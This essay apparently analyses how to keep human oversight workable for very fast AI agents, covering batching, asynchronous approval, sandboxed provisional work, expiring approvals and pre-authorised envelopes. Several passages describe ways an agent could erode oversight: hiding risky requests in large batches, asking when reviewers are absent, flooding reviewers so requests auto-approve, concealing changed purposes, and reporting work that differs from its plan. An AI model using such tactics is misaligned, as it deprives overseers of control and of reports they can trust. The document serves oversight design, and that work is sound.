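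Not Even Past's review of Alejandro Cañeque's *The King's Living Image* calls it inaccurate to treat the formula as proof of a Latin American contempt for law, as popular accounts often do.

The exception let an official hold back from doing something his superiors had ordered, but it gave him no right to start something they hadn't approved. Under a similar exception, an AI agent ordered to delete old records could suspend the deletion if it found that a customer still used them, and report the problem. That would be valuable when an instruction has gone out of date, but it wouldn't help an agent that is waiting for permission to act.

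The Spanish case supports the idea that people will disclose departing from orders if they have a lawful way to do so. Viceroys wrote to the Council about what they had suspended, while East India captains left no confessions. But the viceroys were mostly defending a policy and the captains were making money, so a right to suspend orders would probably not have persuaded many captains to report their profits.

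### Space crews on a delayed line

Studies of space crews have the experimental control that the colonial cases lack, but their delays are much shorter. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes an experiment in which three astronauts and 18 people on the ground worked through ten tasks. For four of the tasks, the experimenters delayed every voice, text and video message by 50 seconds each way. There was one delayed task for each combination of high or low importance and high or low novelty. They included cleaning, spacesuit maintenance and loading a cargo craft.

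After each task, the participants rated performance on a nine-point scale and answered questions about stress, support from the other side and how well they had understood one another. The astronauts also rated the crew's mood and how much freedom they had in their work. Kintz and Palinkas report that the delays were associated with problems in performance and mood. I-Connect007, a trade publication, adds that astronauts became frustrated when they needed an answer quickly.

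That result comes from one crew and four delayed tasks. The delay was also modest, since five questions in an hour-long task would add a little over eight minutes of waiting. Mission managers had chosen 50 seconds as a delay that wouldn't endanger the station, and they were reluctant to include dangerous work. One astronaut wanted a whole day with the delay switched on, to see what happens as a crew falls further behind. An agent with many check-ins would have the same problem, and tests of single tasks would miss it.

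The study doesn't show whether the astronauts consulted mission control less. Kintz and Palinkas chose tasks that required more than four messages, and they don't report how many the crew sent. Their questions about freedom come closest to measuring this, but an astronaut can feel free to choose a method and still call the ground just as often. After the mission, the astronauts suggested asking whether delays changed the way they communicated with the ground.

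The crew also had little room to act alone. Palinkas, Chou and colleagues note in *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance* that staff on the ground still largely control space operations, from flight rules and schedules to solving problems.

Studies of crews that make more of their own decisions during longer isolation have had mixed results. Larson, Gokhman and colleagues (2019) describe a study in which Russian crew members' performance scores rose under high autonomy while their European colleagues' scores fell. The sample was too small, and the cultural differences too large, to isolate the effect of autonomy. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance, Workload* (2025) reports on a 21-day simulated mission with a delay of 20 minutes each way. The study measured performance, workload and stress in the mission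 controllers, who correspond to the human reviewers here. Neither study shows whether a crew stops asking mission control. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA’s Human-Systems Operations*, a systematic review, found few studies of how people solve problems at the longest delays expected on Mars missions.

Even delays of seconds affect supervisors. Round-trip communication with the crews of NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon should take 4 to 14 seconds, compared with about 3 in the Apollo programme. Judging by past faults on Apollo and the space station, Parisi (2024) reports that even this delay could make it harder for ground controllers to oversee a crew. An astronaut may have finished a step by the time a controller objects to it. Michigan State University's *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (2026) identifies shared attention across teams as the main link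 between communication delay and performance. If that also holds for AI agents, answering faster may help less than making sure the agent and its reviewer are thinking about the same problem when the answer arrives.

So the crew studies offer some evidence that even short delays frustrate people who need an answer, but they don't settle whether the delays make those people ask less often.

### Where the analogy fails

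In all the colonial cases, the world kept changing while people waited. A merchant who asked permission to buy pepper would have lost the deal long before the reply came, and in Mexico a labour decree could arrive after another bad harvest. Distant officials needed discretion largely because their superiors couldn't know local conditions in time. However fast an agent works, the world around it changes at its usual pace, so after an overnight review most of what the reviewer knew is usually still true. The agent may have a great deal to explain but few outside changes to report. It therefore lacks much of the justification that colonial officials had for acting alone, and the gains from the captains' independence probably overstate what a fast agent's independence would bring.

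But officials in Batavia had a city to run while they waited, and captains had ports to visit. If a brain-like AGI keeps running during a review, the people and machines around it will seem to it to barely move, and it may have only its own thoughts and some software to occupy it. Isolated crews were closer to this situation, though they still had meals and one another. These historical cases may therefore lead us to underestimate how strongly an agent would want to end the wait.

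Later punishment also works differently for agents. A Spanish official could lose his property after the *residencia*, and an English captain could lose his bond. An operator can do more to an agent, such as retrain it or restore an earlier copy, but the threat deters only an agent that cares about what happens to it or its plans. Operators also have better evidence than the Council of the Indies did, because they can keep a complete log that the agent can't edit, though its length makes it hard to read.

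A brain-like AGI might share some of the captains' motives. The captains wanted money, and on Byrnes's account it could acquire similar wants. It might learn to want computing time, for example, and find that slow supervision let it take some. It is harder to say whether it would also acquire the motives that held people back. Phelan thinks that Spain's officials, despite their quarrels, felt a personal stake in the success of the system they served. About 73 per cent of the English voyages between 1680 and 1764 lack the signs of private trade that Erikson and Bearman looked for, although punishment was years away. Some of those captains may have had no good opportunity, or hidden their trade well. Others may have held back out of loyalty, conscience or concern for their reputations at home. A designer who left those motives out could not count on the same restraint.

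## Batching: putting many questions into one check-in

A fast agent can batch its requests, collecting several and putting them to the reviewer in one check-in, much as an official in Batavia saved up his questions for the next ship home. The reviewer then interrupts her own work once instead of once per request. The agent needs other work to do while the requests accumulate, or each one would hold it up.

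### From requests to separate answers

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new server. It needs approval to copy the records, delete the old ones, email the customers and rename some folders. The program that runs the agent collects these requests in a list instead of sending each one immediately. Before the batch goes out, the agent should merge duplicates and withdraw requests it no longer needs. This matters most for a brain-like AGI that keeps running while it waits, because at k = 1,000 a request that has waited an hour would be 42 subjective days old.

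The program then groups requests that depend on each other. If the reviewer refused the copying but approved the deletion, the company would lose its records, so refusing the copy must also cancel the deletion. Grouping can also reveal harm that no single request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

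The next step is to rank the requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. On that basis, the deletion goes first, then the email, which nobody can recall, and then the folder names. A separate program should do the ranking, because the agent could put a risky request near the bottom to get a quick answer.

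How the program presents each request also matters. Approving a script called setup.py looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts like this in 31 of 290 user reports. Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
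|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect brought a further gain, but that could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fuller displays. They also took about twice as long to judge the fuller displays as the short description.

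Finally, the reviewer answers each group separately, and the program passes each answer to the task that needs it.

### How often the agent would check in

Let questions arise at a rate of r per hour, and let each cost h for every hour it waits. Each check-in also has a fixed cost c, mainly the interruption, however many questions it contains. If the agent checks in every t hours, a batch contains rt questions that have waited t/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is

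c/t + rht/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

t = √(2c/(rh))

Businesses use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

With one question per subjective hour, h = 10 and c = 50, the best interval is about 3.2 subjective hours, and each batch has about three questions. At k = 1,000, the reviewer would have to check in every 11 seconds. If she is available only once an hour, she receives 1,000 questions at each check-in, which take nearly 17 hours to read at a minute each.

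A reviewer has just as much to read in a batch as she would if the agent checked in every 11 seconds. Batching reduces interruptions but not reading time, so the agent also has to ask fewer questions.

The example assumes that the agent's losses grow with subjective time. A suspended language-model agent, or any agent whose goal depends on the clock, might instead lose 10 per question per clock hour. Its preferred interval still shrinks as k grows, but more slowly.

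| Speed ratio (k) | Best interval, subjective waiting cost | Best interval, clock waiting cost | Questions per clock hour | Reading time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 minutes | 1 hour | 10 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 1.9 minutes | 19 minutes | 100 | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 11 seconds | 6 minutes | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 10,000 | 7 days |

At this rate of asking, and at a minute per question, one agent fully occupies one reviewer at k = 60. The fastest commercial services already exceed that speed. Reviewers may need less than a minute, but even at the 33 seconds per question that Hossain and colleagues measured for their fullest display, an agent at k = 1,000 would produce nine hours of reading every hour.

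Pausing the agent while the reviewer reads would keep questions from piling up, but the agent would lose most of its speed. An agent at k = 1,000 would work for 11 seconds, then stop for just over three minutes while the reviewer read its three questions. It would do about 57 hours of thinking per clock hour instead of 1,000.

The formula also leaves out the work lost when a mistake is found late. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model how an early error spoils later steps, so that someone who checks only at the end may have to redo most of the job. In their test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5 per cent less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end. If an agent keeps working while a question waits, h should therefore also include the work it might have to redo, which shortens the interval further.

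### How much a reviewer can take

Waits become long well before a reviewer reaches her limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the standard queueing formula to human review. If questions arrive at random and each takes exactly a minute to review, that formula gives an average wait of half a minute at 30 questions an hour and 4.5 minutes at 54. At 59 an hour the average wait is about half an hour, or 20 subjective days at k = 1,000, and at 60 it grows without limit.

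Bartolucci and Vivo also derive a reviewer's best policy under such pressure, which is to check fewer items and check them less thoroughly, because every minute she spends on one item delays all the others. Some of the errors she misses come back later as repair work and make the queue longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that if demand keeps growing and review capacity doesn't, the share of demand that gets a review must shrink in proportion. So each time an agent's speed doubles, the share of its questions that can reach the reviewer halves.

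Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how overloading a reviewer affects safety. A guard program scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk and escalated the riskier ones to a reviewer, which was simulated by a formula. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action for a set number of reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review until it caught only 20 per cent. The simulation did not include rest breaks.

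| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, safety peaks before every action is escalated, because reviewing harmless actions uses up attention that the dangerous ones need. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it can't establish where the peak lies for real people, or whether there is one. The simulation also used AI personas with different attitudes to risk, but only to measure how far reviewers might disagree about which actions are risky.

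By the same formula, if a guard escalated every action but ranked all 83 dangerous ones first, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews would let 37 per cent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 42 per cent at the safest share in the table. But no guard is likely to rank that well, and Turan's did poorly on these deliberately difficult cases.

Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is some evidence that people get fatigued. But asking fewer questions doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group wrote standing rules beforehand, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. The share of overreaching actions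 that this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that judged every action. Under the rules, 148 overreaching actions went through, and people had personally approved 133 of them. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the study doesn't refute the fatigue argument, but it suggests that people can approve things carelessly without being overloaded.

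In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds that maximum, the operator should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Only adding reviewers avoids making the agents wait longer.

### Do people review plans more carefully?

An agent can ask fewer questions if the reviewer approves a plan for a whole job. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a coding agent, Devin, that asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code. Anthropic reports rejection rates for Claude Code of 39 per cent for plans and 3 per cent for single prompts, which seem to support this approach.

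Some of that gap may arise because a plan has many steps and a user can reject it over any one of them. If users objected to 3 per cent of steps, independently of one another, they would reject 39 per cent of 16-step plans without reading any more carefully. Most plans are probably shorter. In the coding sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), agents stated a median of six planned steps, and the same calculation gives a rejection rate of 17 per cent.

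Users may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design, and changing course is easy before the work starts. Prompts to approve a single action give them less to object to. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

A prompt that contains only a command also gives the user little to judge it by. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a short description refused 27 per cent of requests, while those who saw all the facts with their combined effect refused 45 per cent. Both groups judged the same mix of harmful and harmless requests.

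The rejection rates alone are weak evidence that people review plans more carefully than single prompts. A fair test would put the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others, then count how many people in each group caught it.

Agents also don't always follow their plans, although Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the work afterwards when the agent had strayed from its plan, so many of these changes were probably harmless. But the agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, and the further an agent had strayed, the more its report resembled the plan instead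 of the work. A reviewer who approved the plan and read only the report could easily miss the change.

Reviewing plans is still worthwhile because it saves reviewers a lot of reading. A person who makes sixty decisions an hour can oversee much more work when each decision covers a whole job. An action that nobody can undo should still get its own check just before it happens, when the reviewer can see the actual file and recipient.

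### Hidden, bundled and urgent requests

A long batch can hide one harmful request, whether an attacker planted it or the agent made it by mistake. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones and a reviewer who begins to tire after 25 reviews. When the guard sent the reviewer 88 per cent of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. When the guard sent only 26 per cent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

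Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known-bad requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. An operator could use that count to judge whether reviewers are still reading the requests, which they can't judge from an approval rate.

Requiring one answer for the whole batch creates a different problem, because the reviewer may have to approve an action she knows is harmful in order to get the good ones. Suppose 19 actions would each do 1 unit of good and one would do 10 units of harm. Accepting the batch yields a net 9 units of good and refusing it yields none, so she should accept. If she could answer each request separately, she could refuse the harmful one and keep all 19 units. An "approve all" button brings the problem back, because a tired reviewer can press it before she reaches the harmful request. A brain-like AGI that learns on the job might discover that reviewers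 approve its risky requests more often in large batches, and start to bundle them that way.

Batching can also hold back requests that can't wait. If an agent has paid the wrong supplier and the bank can reverse the payment only until four o'clock, it is useless to ask for permission to reverse it in the five o'clock batch. *SARC* (2026) treats human review as too slow whenever the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. Ranking requests by harm doesn't prevent this, because it determines what the reviewer reads first but not when the batch goes out.

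A natural rule is to interrupt the reviewer when holding a request until the next check-in would cost more than c. But if the agent counts waiting in subjective time, almost every request would justify an interruption. Halfway through the hour at k = 1,000, the next check-in is 500 subjective hours away. At 10 per subjective hour, holding an ordinary question would cost 5,000, while sending it would cost 50. At 10 per clock hour, holding it would cost only 5, so it can stay in the batch while the request to reverse the payment goes out at once. The operator should therefore set the waiting costs by the clock rather than leave them to an agent that gains from calling everything urgent.

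## Asynchronous approval: working while the answer is pending

After requesting approval for one action or a batch, an agent can carry on with other work until the answer comes. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for a person's input. With asynchronous approval, only the branch of work that needs the answer pauses. Developers use "asynchronous" loosely, though. *Sema Code* (2026) applies the word to a protocol in which the agent still stops until the user decides.

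### Request, hold and resume

Suppose the agent moving customer records is about to delete the old copy. The program that runs the agent saves the exact command and the point the agent had reached, and sends the reviewer a numbered request. The request names the table to delete and the conditions that make the deletion sensible: the new copy has passed its checks, and no other program still reads the old one. In the system *Agent-First Tool API* describes, the agent immediately gets the request's number and can work on other tasks.

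Here the agent could write the documentation for the new server, but it couldn't reuse the old server's disk space, because that depends on the deletion. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification, requires such systems to hold every action that depends on a held one. Once too many actions are pending, the system must refuse new ones.

When the answer arrives, the program uses the number to find the held action it belongs to, as in *SemaClaw* (2026), where several agents can have requests pending at once. An approval shouldn't trigger the action directly. In *Faramesh* (2026), an approval only updates the system's records, and the system then evaluates the action again. *Right to History* (2026) sends the approved action back through the usual checks, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the hold.

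If the person refuses, the program drops the held action and everything that depended on it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends telling the agent that the action did not happen and who refused it, because "denied" alone encourages the agent to retry or look for a workaround.

An agent with other work to do should usually ask early. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent that is missing a fact should search old records first if it has nothing else to do and the search looks promising. If it has one unit of independent work, it can do better by asking immediately, because the answer may arrive while it works. In their numerical example, asking immediately raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 50 to 75 per cent, so asynchronous approval can lengthen the reviewer's queue even when it shortens one agent's wait.

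### The longest chain of approvals

Suppose a project needs 2,000 human-equivalent hours of thinking and ten approvals of eight hours each, and each request depends on the previous answer. At k = 1,000, the agent thinks for two hours and waits for 80, so the project takes 82 hours. At k = 10,000, it takes 80.2 hours. If only two of the approvals must be done in sequence, and the reviewer can handle the others at the same time, the project takes 18 hours at k = 1,000.

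| Approvals in the longest chain | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, agent idle during reviews | 280 hours | 82 hours | 80.2 hours |
| Ten, all thinking done during reviews | 200 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Two, agent idle during reviews | 216 hours | 18 hours | 16.2 hours |

Working during the reviews helps a slow agent much more than a fast one. At k = 10, the agent can save 80 hours. At k = 1,000, it can save at most two hours, because the project contains only two hours of thinking. To stay busy through a single eight-hour review, it would need 8,000 human-equivalent hours of independent work, four times the whole project.

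Removing one approval from the chain saves eight hours, however fast the agent is. Doubling the agent's speed halves its thinking time, which saves eight hours at k = 125 and less at higher values of k. The fastest commercial services already have k in the low hundreds, so for a project like this their customers would save more time by reorganising the approvals than by buying a faster model.

The order in which an agent works can make the chain of dependent steps look longer than it is. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traced six consecutive steps of a coding agent and found that the longest chain of real dependencies had four. In the records project, the agent can ask about the budget and the wording of the customer email on the first morning. The deletion has to come after the copying, but the reviewer might approve both together, on condition that the copy passes a named test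 before the deletion runs.

The saving also depends on why a review takes eight hours. If the reviewer spends half an hour reading and the request sits in her queue for the other seven and a half, five requests filed together would all have answers after ten hours, and two rounds would bring the project to 22 hours. If she needs eight hours of study for each request, ten requests take her 80 hours in any order.

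### Provisional work and undo

An agent can also start on the work that depends on the answer, as long as someone can undo that work. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the files and programs it needs. The operator releases the results if the request is approved and deletes the copy if it is denied.

Most research on this kind of guessing ahead, called speculative execution, aims to hide the delays of slow tools. In the system by Yu and colleagues, a small model guesses the main agent's next action and runs it in a sandbox while the current action is still running. The system keeps the result only if the main agent then chooses the same action and the files that action read haven't changed. This made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 programming tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. If an agent spends a fraction f of its time waiting for tools, hiding all of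 that time can make it at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) lets a small model run several steps ahead. This cut delays by 18.6 per cent on telecoms support tasks with no loss of accuracy, and by 44.9 per cent on the AppWorld benchmark, where agents completed slightly fewer tasks. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) estimates that remembering past tasks raises the time saving in a simulated household from about 28 to over 50 per cent. Wrong guesses still use computing power, and *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (2025) lets users choose how much to pay for speed.

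A person's answer may be easier to guess than what these systems predict, though none of them tries to guess it. Yu and colleagues' system accepted 42 per cent of its small model's guesses, while Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and 61 per cent of plans. An agent that assumed it would get approval at every stage could work through all ten in a sandbox in two hours and file ten requests together, each conditional on the ones before it. If the reviewer approved them all in one eight-hour round, the project would take ten hours instead of 82. If her answers were independent, she would approve all ten 74 per cent of the time at the approval rate for prompts, but less than 1 per cent of the time at the rate for plans.

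The sandbox can also give the reviewer better evidence. The command "make clean" removes temporary files in one project but could delete the source code in another, because its effect depends on a separate file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox and gives an approver a short report of what it did. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rate of harmful outcomes was 7.8 per cent, compared with at least 35.3 per cent for six existing systems. The approver was a language model, but a person could use the same report. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a person reviews the accumulated changes before the system makes them permanent.

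Undo has limits, and some of them matter more to a fast agent:

- Nobody can recall an email or a payment by restoring files. Wu and colleagues cut off the sandbox's network access for this reason, and *AOSpec* (2026) excludes any action whose effects it can't isolate. If the fourth stage of a project depends on customers' replies to an email in the third, the agent has to wait for permission to send it.
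- Making the copy takes time. Yu and colleagues report 10 to 60 seconds for a full snapshot, which is 3 to 17 subjective hours at k = 1,000. *DeltaBox* (2026) brings this down to milliseconds. It also restores running programs along with the files, since restoring only the files leaves the two out of step.
- A correct restoration can still be unsafe. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found that going back to an earlier state can break the dependencies that justify security-relevant records. For example, if someone withdrew a permission after the snapshot, restoring it might bring the permission back.

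Undoing provisional work also means undoing the agent's memory of it. An operator can remove the work from a language-model agent's transcript and notes. But a brain-like AGI would have learned from the work, so it would remain changed even after the operator deleted the sandbox. The operator could restore the AGI from a saved copy, but it would then lose everything else it had learned during the review.

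### Approvals that go out of date

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often an approval expires before anyone uses it. They replayed decisions from five simulated control systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent of initially correct approvals were wrong eight control steps later.

Giving each approval its own lifetime reduced this to between 0 and 1.8 per cent. The lifetime is the distance to the safety limit divided by the recent rate of change. If a network may lose at most 10 per cent of its data packets, now loses 6 per cent, and that figure has been changing by about one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. A sudden jump can still cross the limit before the approval expires.

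Answering faster wouldn't always have helped. In two of the five systems, the correct verdict had changed in nearly half of all cases after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference. In a third system, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight. An operator therefore needs to know how quickly the relevant facts change before deciding how long an approval should last.

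Approvals can also fail because they never covered the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examines 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval survived a change that should have cancelled it, as when someone approved a script and its contents then changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover. The remedy is to check five things at the moment of action:

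- the permission is still in force;
- the facts behind it are still true;
- any earlier steps it depends on are complete;
- the action is exactly the approved one;
- the branch of work that requested it is still active.

All five have to belong to the same approval. Suppose a reviewer approves a change to version 7 of a document. After the document is updated to version 8, she approves the change again, then withdraws the second approval. A program that doesn't check this could combine the live permission for version 7 with the up-to-date facts for version 8 and act on an approval that nobody gave.

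The agent must also be unable to skip the check. *Mind the Gap* (2025) rewrites users' instructions to tell the agent to confirm the facts immediately before acting, but this works only if the agent obeys. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the necessary password to a separate program, which compares the action with a record of what the reviewer approved. Any later change to the approved document or code voids the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also compares the changes an action made with the approved ones before making them permanent. In its tests, this caught the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

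### When the agent has changed

These checks cover the world and the action, but the agent can change too. A brain-like AGI that keeps running at k = 1,000 experiences 11 subjective months during an eight-hour review. Suppose it asked for access to the customer database in order to move the records. By the time the reviewer agrees, it has finished that plan in the sandbox and intends to use the access for a different one. Every check passes because the permission is still valid, the facts are the same and the command is identical, but the reviewer's reason for approving no longer applies.

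The request should therefore state the purpose, and the approval should lapse if the purpose changes. But if every change of plan cancels the approval, a fast agent may never be approved. An AGI that revised its plan once every subjective month would revise it about eleven times before each answer. It would have to leave the branch awaiting approval unchanged during the review and do its new thinking on other branches.

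An AGI whose values have changed might also conceal its new purpose. The operator can avoid relying on its honesty by having a separate program carry out the approved action and by not letting agents request open-ended access. Deleting one named table has the same effect whatever the agent wants by the time approval arrives, but an agent with access to a database could use it for almost any purpose.

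A language-model agent's values are unlikely to drift while it waits for approval, but its plan can change if it works on other branches and writes notes that it reads when it resumes the paused one.

### Work that depends on a yes

Provisional work gives the agent more to lose from a refusal. In the earlier ask-or-act example, an agent at k = 1,000 that discounted subjective time still preferred to wait eight hours for approval of an action worth 1. Suppose the reviewer is late, the answer is still eight hours away, and the agent has meanwhile done further work that is useful only if she approves. Once that work is worth about 1.2, the agent loses more from the delay than it gains from the review, so it prefers to act without approval.

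The work an agent does while waiting has real future value if the answer is yes, so its incentive to get approval differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist because of what they have already put in. A faster agent can produce more of this work before the answer comes. The same incentive could lead the agent to argue with a refusal, and it would have had the equivalent of months to prepare its case against a reviewer who spent an hour on the request.

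An operator can limit how much provisional work depends on one pending approval, and can also leave out of the request how much of that work is already done. The reviewer needs to know what the proposed action would do, but learning that the agent has already completed the next six stages mainly makes it harder to refuse.

Another remedy is for the agent to use its speed to prepare for both answers, so that it has a finished alternative if the human refuses. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* offers some evidence that this helps. When coding agents lost permission to publish to a company's live system, a protected service refused their attempts. Their instructions named a test system they were still allowed to use, and agents running three leading models published there in 11 of 12 cases.

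### What silence should mean

If no answer comes before a deferred action's time runs out, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* requires the system to refuse the action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) instead lets each organisation choose whether to end the request or keep holding it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes escalating the decision to a person or another agent with more authority.

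We can compare these rules using the earlier example, where acting without asking was worth 0.89 and asking a reliable reviewer was worth 0.99. In the table, we leave out any loss from delay and assume that the second reviewer answers nine requests in ten.

| First reviewer answers in time | Refuse on silence | Proceed on silence | Ask a second reviewer, then refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
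| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Never | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

If an agent treats silence as approval, a reviewer who never answers in time only delays what the agent would have done anyway. An Electric Elves assistant treated silence this way when it cancelled its group's research meeting after five minutes without a reply.

Letting an agent proceed when no one answers also rewards it for asking when the reviewer is unlikely to answer. Suppose a reviewer answers 95 per cent of requests within the time limit on weekday mornings and 5 per cent at 3 a.m. An action that she would refuse has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead if the agent asks on a weekday morning and a 95 per cent chance if it asks at 3 a.m. The agent doesn't need to plan this. If training rewards completed actions and misses some of the harm they cause, it will reinforce whatever timing allowed them to go ahead.

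An agent could also delay the reviewer's answers by sending her extra requests. If she already gets 54 requests an hour that each take a minute to review, and unanswered requests are approved automatically after ten minutes, five extra harmless requests an hour would push the average wait well past that limit.

Treating silence as refusal removes these incentives but gives the agent a reason not to ask. In the example, an agent that can act without approval gains by doing so once the reviewer lets more than about one request in ten expire. *Right to History* makes this worse by charging the agent a fifth of an action's reserved budget for a refusal and counting a timeout as a refusal. The charge discourages careless requests, but it also penalizes the agent for the reviewer's slowness. An operator could keep the charge for real refusals and waive it for timeouts, which don't show whether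 the action was a good one.

In the table, escalation does about as well as proceeding on silence, and it lets no harmful action through. It needs a second reviewer who is available and competent, and it has to end in a refusal or a hold if that reviewer doesn't answer either. An agent might still learn to ask when the first reviewer is away, if the second is more lenient or knows less about the work.

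Refusing an unanswered request isn't always the cautious choice. If an agent notices that a faulty program is paying the same invoice every minute and asks to stop it, each minute without an answer costs money. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore has the policy define a safe default for each case. The operator has to choose those cases before the agent asks, so the permission to stop the payments comes from her decision and not from the reviewer's silence.

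## Pre-authorised action envelopes

An action envelope is a range of actions that the operator approves once, within stated limits, so the agent can take them without checking in. A small one might be a standing permission to stop a program that pays the same invoice every minute. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate this way, by approving rules instead of every decision. Under its definition, an agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or holds back outside it.

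A pre-authorised envelope can save a fast agent far more time than batching or asynchronous approval. The project with ten eight-hour approvals in a row took 82 hours at k = 1,000, but would take two hours if one envelope covered all ten decisions. However, the operator has to decide what the agent may do before seeing any of the particular cases.

### One complete envelope

The example below is for an agent that buys laboratory supplies. Its spending terms resemble those in the Agentic Payment Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user set allowed payees, a range for each amount, a total budget and a range of dates.

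| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep four weeks' supply of everything on the laboratory's stock list |
| Permitted actions | Compare prices, order listed items from 12 named suppliers, cancel its own orders, return unopened goods |
| Limit on each action | $2,000 an order, including delivery |
| Limits on total effect | $10,000 in any seven days and $30,000 in all, counting unpaid orders; at most $3,000 on goods that suppliers won't take back |
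| Forbidden actions | Adding a supplier, changing bank details, signing a contract that renews itself, dividing one purchase among several orders, writing to a supplier after opening unpublished research files |
| Expiry | After 30 days, 200 orders or $30,000, whichever comes first |
| Revocation | The laboratory manager or finance officer can end the permission at any time, for all suppliers or just one; the payment program then blocks unsent orders and cancels sent ones where it can |
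| Reporting | A log of each order and the term that permits it, a daily summary, and a notice when spending reaches 80 per cent of a limit |
| Outside the envelope | Hold the order, ask the manager, continue with other orders; if no answer comes, don't buy |

An order for $1,400 of gloves from a listed supplier goes through without the manager's approval. A $2,600 drum of solvent needs that approval, and so does a cheaper drum from an unlisted supplier. Some orders have to wait even though they meet every standing limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an $8,000 order that fits the envelope but lacks a compliance clearance that each such order needs. In the laboratory, the equivalent might be a safety officer's signature for a dangerous chemical.

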